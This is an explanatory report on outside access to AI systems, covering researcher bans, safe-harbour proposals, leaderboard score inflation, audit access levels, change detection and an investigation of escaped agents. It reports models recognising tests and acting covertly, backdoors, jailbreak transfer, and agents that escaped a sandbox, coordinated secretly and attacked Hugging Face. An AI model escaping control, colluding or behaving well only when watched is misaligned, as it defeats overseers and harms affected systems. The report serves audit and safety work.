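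Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check what those researchers did or what reasons the companies gave. They also described enforcement at OpenAI as often lax.

The paper does describe a case involving Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, found with Gary Marcus that it could produce images very close to copyrighted ones. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Replacing an account was expensive because the company gave no refunds and blocked banned users' credit cards and email addresses. It also added penalties for such research to its terms, which told users whose copyright infringement cost the company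 money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Among the AI companies in the review, this is the clearest sign of a developer using its rules against embarrassing research. But Midjourney also had a commercial reason to discourage people from producing infringing images, whatever their purpose.

Suspensions can affect researchers who never lose an account. Longpre and colleagues report that some chose safer topics or shared findings only with close contacts. These impressions come from informal conversations among people who had decided to do the research anyway, so they leave out anyone the rules deterred entirely. Much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers without risking a ban, and on OpenAI's popular products. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory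 Gap*, describe a similar pattern in social media research, where Twitter became the most studied platform because its API used to be open. A company may therefore have fewer problems on record because it is harder to study.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue them. In the United States, a developer might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to penalise researchers' accounts.

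In return, researchers would report faults promptly, protect users' privacy, and keep a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Researchers who ignored these rules would lose the protection. The company could not have the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, a right that Meta and Anthropic had under their existing policies for security research.

The technical promise is harder to keep because a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon may type the same request as someone who wants the weapon, and the company has to respond before it knows which one it is dealing with. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give them traceable API keys, with each organisation answering for misuse by the people it approved. Alternatively, a company could keep suspending suspicious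 accounts but offer an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. Advance approval would cause fewer interruptions, but a company could favour friendly partner organisations. Appeals would be open to anyone, though a researcher might lose weeks of work while waiting.

Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal charges. The proposal also covers only systems that are already public, so a company could keep both promises and still refuse to let outsiders test its next model before release.

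OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same authors, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

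Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for help, since it can recommend exemptions from section 1201. In October 2024, the Office recommended against an exemption for AI safety research, reasoning that the obstacles came mostly from companies' terms of service and control over accounts; an exemption would not have restored suspended accounts.

### Facebook and two research projects in 2021

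Social media companies had similar disputes with researchers earlier. The Ad Observatory at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook and information about why Facebook had shown them. Facebook told the project to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut them off from tools they used to study misinformation.

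Facebook said the extension collected data without permission, including data about people who hadn't installed it, and that it was enforcing a privacy programme required by its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers whose names were already public. A commission official then wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not stop it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter undermined the suggestion that Facebook had no choice, but left open whether the extension was a privacy risk.

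Laura Edelson, one of the project's leaders, said the ban came hours after she had told Facebook that the team was studying disinformation about the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The timing looks suspicious, but Facebook had made the same objection to the extension ten months earlier, before the attack.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, used a similar method to study Instagram, which Facebook also owned. Its volunteers installed an add-on that recorded what appeared in their feeds, and the first results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures showing bare skin. Facebook disputed the method. In May 2021 it told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Instagram's terms and raised problems under European privacy law, because the add-on gathered posts by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch said it deleted those people's data immediately.

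AlgorithmWatch took Facebook's mention of a "more formal engagement" as a threat to sue and ended the project in July. Facebook said it had no plan to sue and had wanted the research to continue within its rules. The research stopped without Facebook closing anyone's account, so a count of suspended accounts would miss this case.

The privacy question applies only partly to AI. A researcher who tests a chatbot with invented questions doesn't collect strangers' posts, so the best reason Facebook gave doesn't apply. But an AI company receives every request a tester sends and can stop answering at any point, whereas Facebook couldn't easily see what an extension on a volunteer's computer was recording.

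### Choosing the best of 27 scores

Developers can also let outsiders test many versions of a model and then publish only the result they like. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. Visitors ask a question and pick the better of two answers from unnamed models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies had privately tested several variants of a model there without having to publish all the scores. Meta had tested 27 variants in the months before it released Llama 4.

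The best of several scores tends to be too high, even when every variant is equally good. A model's score depends partly on which visitors happen to vote and what they ask. If 27 identical models each get a slightly different score by chance, the top one is probably the luckiest. Its expected score is

expected best score = true score + *c* × typical error

where *c* grows with the number of variants. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, *c* is 0 for one variant, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. On the Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the typical error after *N* votes against evenly matched opponents is about 347 divided by the square root of *N*. Combining the two gives the inflation from luck alone.

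| Identical variants tested | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |

A 13-point lead means winning about 52% of votes instead of 50%. Few users would notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places when the leading models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies ended up 17 points apart, with four other models between them.

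If the score keeps updating as new people vote after the release, the effect of luck fades but real differences between the variants remain. If voters prefer one of the 27 variants, choosing it is ordinary product development, and its high score is accurate as long as the company releases that variant. Meta released a different one. In April 2025 it advertised a score of 1,417, second place at the time, for what it called an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick. The version that the public could download came 32nd when the Arena tested it. The Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was customised to please voters.

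The Arena disputed much of the study. It said that any developer could submit as many models as it liked, so companies that submitted fewer were not being treated unfairly. It also said that it had publicly described its testing of unreleased models in March 2024, and that publishing scores for models nobody else could try made no sense. Singh and colleagues had asked for roughly that when they urged the Arena to forbid companies from retracting scores and to limit how many variants each could test at once. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but that doesn't affect the basic statistical argument.

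Meta could have answered most of the objection much more simply, by writing "best of 27" beside the score. Readers could then have allowed for some luck without learning anything about the 26 variants Meta left out.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can explain a company's records and tell them which ones to request. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

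The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak and suspected the three employees of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help analyse the break-in. Security staff asked to see the employees' personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

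Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

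OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She also said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

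OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described in their public letter. The company said it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using the app wasn't the only reason it fired them. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source for the article, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

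Both sides agree that messages to an outside researcher played a part, at least for Balesni and Korbak, but they disagree about whether the messages contained anything confidential. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. The messages might have settled this, but some have disappeared. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot test its account, though an employer can have good legal reasons for keeping a personnel file private.

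The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hadn't happened when the Journal's report appeared, so the dismissals don't show that OpenAI cut off an evaluator. OpenAI had just announced that it had run a trial in which people from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

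The firings may still have made evaluators' work harder. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable whichever side is right, since employees can't tell what contact is allowed. In the letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives later asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

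### Why the known cases can't give a rate

People know about these cases because Southen, Edelson, AlgorithmWatch and the former OpenAI employees complained publicly, and most of them had little left to lose by it. Evaluators under contract could lose future access by complaining, so their lack of public complaints could mean that developers treat them well or that they don't want to take that risk.

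The number of researchers who kept their access is also unknown. If ten researchers lost their accounts in a year, that would be a fifth of the people doing this kind of work if there were 50 of them, but 0.2% if there were 5,000. Longpre and colleagues found suspensions at four of the seven companies they reviewed, but that finding doesn't show how often any of the four suspends researchers. Companies could supply the missing numbers by publishing how many researchers' accounts they suspend, why, and how many they restore on appeal.

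Outsiders have counted removals in one place, Chatbot Arena, because it publishes some of its voting data. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing to voters, while its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Many of the 205 were probably old models that few people would miss, but outsiders could not have learned how many had gone from the official list alone.

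## What outsiders can detect at each level of access

A developer can make an evaluator's account much less useful without closing it. An evaluator who can only send questions and read answers will find many faults, but some tests require access to the model's internal signals, and others require records of how the developer trained it. The level of access also affects whether outsiders notice unannounced changes to a model.

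### The limits of questions and answers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives several reasons for wanting access to more than a model's answers. One is that there are too many possible prompts to test. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a prompt of only ten tokens can take about 10⁵¹ forms. Evaluators have to guess which prompts matter, and they may never try the one that sets off a hidden fault. That fault could be a backdoor, which someone has planted to make the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

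Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a poison, testers can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if the developer later uses the same model internally without the filter. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

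With white-box access, evaluators can use gradients to find small changes to a prompt that make a harmful answer more likely, so they rely less on guesswork. They can also train the model further, as a thief who stole the weights could, to find capabilities that its earlier training suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

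Looking inside a model may also help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. Asking it questions could produce examples of flattery, but balanced answers wouldn't rule it out. Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's activations reveal the user's politics. If they don't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But the evaluator may find no trace because the method was too weak, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are still imperfect.

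Their argument is weaker on jailbreaks. They concede that people writing prompts by hand have produced some of the most effective attacks on language models. Researchers developed several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones. This is evidence that white-box methods are powerful, but also that outsiders can sometimes use them against a closed model without the developer's permission.

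Other faults are easier to find in records, such as training data, than in the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Questioning a model trained on that data would have been a poor way to find it.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but say that it works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They also say the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is true only if the system responds to auditors as it does to other users. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act, claiming there would "always be better methods" of checking a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as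 testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

### What more access adds in experiments

In an auditing game run by Marks and colleagues (2025), auditors tried to discover a language model's hidden objective. Auditors with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. Because the successful auditors had both weights and data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. One team's failure also doesn't prove that the task is impossible through an API.

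Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access in smaller steps in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. Access ranged from a model's final output, through its probabilities, to the activations of one hidden layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. They also varied the amount of data, measured in queries or example transcripts, and the computing power, measured by the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times.

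One task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes, and the probes had to estimate each gap using 4 to 100 queries. Seeing inside the models barely helped. The gap is the difference between the model's average outputs for the two groups, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to average. With 50 men and 50 women, chance alone would typically move the estimate in the lending example by about 0.10, as much as the gap itself.

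For another task, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that cheats. When an auditor asks about one case, the developer reports the model's response to a similar case with the opposite decision. They scored the probes by AUROC, which here means the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had, because a false "yes" looks the same as a true one. Adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it kept traces of the case the model had actually processed.

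The third task used four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probes had to pick out the lies without seeing those instructions. Without access to any hidden layers, probes scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 after only 100 transcripts and 0.98 after 3,000.

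| Audit task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of more computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Spotting manipulated responses | Adds about 0.19 to AUROC in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Spotting lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

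For lie detection, nearly all the benefit of seeing inside a model came from the single layer nearest the output, so an evaluator who couldn't get the weights could negotiate for that layer's activations. But the four models differed. Probes that read only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Deeper layers kept improving detection on Mistral's model, so an access rule based on Gemma would have given auditors of Mistral's model too little access.

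Deeper access helped much less with unfamiliar lies. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the scores for two of the models fell to about 0.5. Training on more transcripts slightly lowered the scores on new kinds on average, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the original lies.

A fall in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.67 would make a probe almost useless for finding rare lies. Suppose 1 in 100 replies is a lie, and the probe's scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.98, an auditor checking 10,000 replies could catch 93 of the 100 lies while wrongly flagging about 725 honest replies. At 0.67, the auditor would catch 62 lies and wrongly flag about 3,740 honest replies.

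The first two tasks used tiny artificial models, so their exact numbers are a poor guide to commercial systems. Goyal and colleagues also point out that a better method might achieve more with the same access. Their cheating developer used a fairly simple trick, handing over the real activations from the wrong case. A developer that fabricated activations would have more work but might be harder to catch.

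### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are losing value because models increasingly recognise them. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and other recent models have speculated in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it could pass and then cause harm in use.

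Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate at which o3 acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that recognising a test changed o3's behaviour, because the researchers altered the reasoning directly instead of just observing a correlation. The experiment requires permission to edit a model's reasoning, which is more access than an ordinary user has but less than full access to the model's internals.

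The evidence that evaluators need activations comes mostly from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while probes of its activations suggested that it recognised a test without mentioning it 6.5% of the time. Using a newer tool that translates activations into text, Anthropic found signs of unspoken recognition 16% of the time. If these figures are right, an evaluator who reads only the reasoning will miss most cases of test recognition. But the poor results on unfamiliar lies are a reason for caution, since a probe trained to detect test awareness may also respond to something else. Outside evaluators can't check Anthropic's readings without the same access.

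Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress these signals whenever a developer does. It also asks for access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, permission to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards.

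Test awareness mainly undermines good results. If a model misbehaves in a test it has recognised, the evaluator has still found a fault, but if it behaves well, a black-box evaluator can't tell whether it would do so elsewhere. Good results are also the ones a developer is most likely to cite when it releases the model.

### How many questions it takes to notice a change

Outsiders can notice a large change in a hosted model by asking it questions, but they can easily miss a small one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse in 2025. At their peak the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. If a fault like this lowered a model's pass rate on a set of tasks from 90% to 60%, but only on 16% of requests, the overall pass rate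 would fall to about 85%.

A tester can look for that fall by sending the same kind of questions before and after. Two sets of results will differ a little by chance even if nothing has changed, so the tester compares the difference with its typical size under chance:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, *p̄* is their average, and *n* is the number of queries sent to each version. By convention, a z of about 2 or more counts as evidence of a change, because chance alone produces a gap that large in either direction only about 5% of the time.

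With 500 queries per version, chance typically moves the difference by 2.1 percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 85% gives a z of about 2.4. With 100 queries, chance moves it by 4.7 points, and the same fall gives a z of only 1.1. Even 500 queries would reveal the fall only about two-thirds of the time, because the tester's samples will sometimes understate it. To catch it 80% of the time, the tester would need about 690 queries per version.

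Checking more often also produces more false alarms. A tester who ran a fresh comparison on an unchanged model every day for a year, at the 5% significance level, would expect about 18 false alarms.

Rare behaviour is much harder to measure. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 answers, a tester who sends 500 queries has only about a 5% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 queries. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled between two versions of the model, the tester would need to send about 235,000 queries to each. Even at the original rate, a service that answers a million similar requests a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times a day. Charnock and colleagues warn that request limits on public services can stop evaluators from collecting enough answers for statistically significant results. A developer could therefore make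 a rare fault almost impossible to find by lowering an evaluator's limit.

### The ChatGPT study of 2023

Papers on changing models often cite *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, which tested whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. The March 2023 version got 84.0% of 1,000 answers right, and the June version got 51.1%. But the June version called almost every number composite, and half of the numbers were prime, so its score was bound to be near 50%. It had stopped following the instruction to work step by step, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4.

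When asked for an answer without any steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the original fall came from the missing steps. Over the same months, GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% after an update stopped it from giving its answer before its reasoning.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, object that the study compared two openly different versions. OpenAI offered both through its API as dated snapshots, so *Test Before You Deploy* was wrong to say the simultaneous fall in working code happened without a change of version. The study shows how much an update can change a model, but not that OpenAI made a change silently.

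### Checking which model a service runs

Pass rates ignore most of what a model writes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts to two services several times, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and measures how similar the answers are:

difference = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

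For one-word answers, similarity can be the chance that two answers match. Suppose service A answers red and blue equally often when asked for a colour, while service B answers red 90% of the time and blue 10%. Two answers from A match 50% of the time, two from B match 82% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. The difference between the services is the sum of the first two rates minus twice the third, or 0.50 + 0.82 − 1.00 = 0.32. It would be about zero if both services ran the same model. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts agree.

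To check whether luck could explain the difference, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random piles and recalculate the difference between them. A real difference should be larger than almost all of the shuffled ones. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text. It was less likely to detect the mildest form of compression.

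Gao and colleagues then examined 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the original models for comparison. Eleven services gave measurably different answers from the originals, including every Perplexity service tested. The answers from Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than $1.

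A company could fail the test because it compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in the settings, so a failure doesn't prove that it secretly substituted another model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and its services all passed. The paper discloses his role and says that Together AI didn't know about the work until it was published. Anyone can repeat the test with the published code.

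A later method by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025), reduces the number of answers a tester needs from the service to one per prompt. The tester generates about 100 answers on their own copy of the model and uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same model, its answers should spread evenly across the ranks, while a cluster at one end suggests a different model.

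Outsiders can't use this method on a closed model because they don't have a copy. They can only compare its current answers with earlier ones, and only if somebody saved those before the change. A researcher who becomes suspicious in June needs answers from May. Even then, a match shows only that the service hasn't noticeably changed since May, and the May version may already have differed from the one described in the developer's safety report.

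### What word probabilities add

Grey-box access makes this kind of monitoring much cheaper. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent each service the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. Further training usually alters all of a model's weights slightly, so even a reply to "x" can reveal the change. The researchers tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, alongside two tests that use only the models' answers.

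| Test | What the tester must see | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Word probabilities | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. Many of the alterations were tiny, which partly explains the low score for Model Equality Testing. Users might not have noticed or cared about some of them.

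Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above normal, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. All but three involved open-weight models, and none were at OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Fireworks and xAI didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The shifts were large enough to be convincing, but nobody has confirmed what caused them.

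Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the working services they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned word probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token tests there but not on OpenAI's own API. Chauvin and colleagues offer no evidence that OpenAI was trying to prevent monitoring. Hurel and colleagues' ratings suggest that developers can also have security reasons to withhold internal signals. A tester who loses word probabilities may have to pay about a thousand times as much for the same monitoring, or check much less often.

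The group's 2026 method recovers much of this ability from answers alone. It looks for prompts to which two replies are almost equally likely, and sends them with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, as low as possible. If *g* is the gap between the model's internal scores for two words and *T* is the temperature, the higher-scoring word appears with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*))

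A tie means *g* is 0 and each word appears half the time. Suppose an update moves the two scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favoured word's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of queries to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so repeating the query a few times would reveal the update. Most prompts don't have a tie, and at low temperatures they get the same reply before and after a small change.

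Chauvin and colleagues found such ties on most of the 131 services they tried. They sent each random input three times and kept any that got different replies, which took fewer than 1,500 requests for a majority of services. The method costs about one-thirtieth as much as earlier black-box tests. It depends on the provider letting users control the temperature, and a tester has to find the ties before the change happens.

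### What no outside test can show

An alarm from a more sensitive test is weaker evidence that users should worry. New chips or a software update can shift a model's probabilities without making its answers worse. Neither Chauvin group's methods can identify the cause, so a tester who gets an alarm still has to run safety tests to find out whether the change matters.

Testers also see only the version that the provider sends them. A provider could recognise the monitoring prompts and answer them from the old model while everyone else gets the new one. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if anyone discovered it. Testers could make this deception harder by varying their prompts and using ordinary accounts, but they would still learn nothing about a version that no outsider can use. They can also miss a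 change by testing the wrong product. In 2025, xAI's Grok had three incidents on the social network X involving altered system prompts, two of which xAI blamed on rogue employees. Someone monitoring the Grok model through an API might not have noticed any of them.

No number of clean answers can prove that a fault is absent. If 30,000 random requests produce no dangerous answer, a tester can be about 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below 1 in 10,000 for requests of that kind. The model could still have a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because random requests would almost never contain the phrase. White-box access lets an evaluator examine the model's internals too, but researchers can't yet analyse a whole large model well enough to rule out such a backdoor.

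Cryptography could answer the narrower question of which model produced an answer. A provider could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular set of weights generated the answer without revealing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues describe a 2024 system that took several minutes to produce each proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot. A newer method is much faster but also needs the provider's cooperation. The developer would also have to publish a fingerprint of the weights it had tested, or outsiders would have nothing to compare the proof with.

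## Investigating an incident after the model was locked away

Nobody can run these tests on a model its developer has switched off. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, and they read much of what the agents had written and done. But they couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had already locked it away, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

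### Three people, six days and seven questions

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and then publicly called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he wanted OpenAI to release the details so others in the industry could study them.

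Hugging Face also had its own logs, which it could study without OpenAI's permission. It traced about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face didn't know which model had carried them out until OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face could work out what the intruders did on its servers, but only OpenAI had records of their instructions and reasoning.

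On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and closed it to research. METR published its proposals for investigating such incidents on the same day. On 29 July the two organisations agreed terms, and the investigation began that evening.

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days at its offices. It invited them back for two more days on 5 August and another two on 15 August, after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

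They had agreed to answer seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

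The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the internal server where agents were leaving messages, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The investigators could not examine the agents' earlier messages to each other, which began in May, or their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems from 13 to 19 July.

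Some of the most awkward facts about OpenAI therefore come only from the company itself. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, its staff linked suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. That day falls within the agreed period, but none of the seven questions was about how well OpenAI responded.

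### What OpenAI could remove from the report

The investigators could describe the general terms of their visit, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property.

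The report opens with a statement that, except where it notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important. But the investigators had seen the redacted material and could have refused to sign the statement, so it is more useful than an assurance from OpenAI would have been.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and Wijk and colleagues changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They don't say which passages it changed, and they stand by their conclusions. Earlier evidence that evaluators soften reports to protect access was mostly anecdotal, but here three evaluators acknowledge the pressure in the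 report itself.

### Why the first two days were not enough

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, chosen by OpenAI, and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. Each transcript records everything one agent did and its written reasoning. The investigators asked for more, and before the first visit ended OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and the full set of about 1.2 million message board entries.

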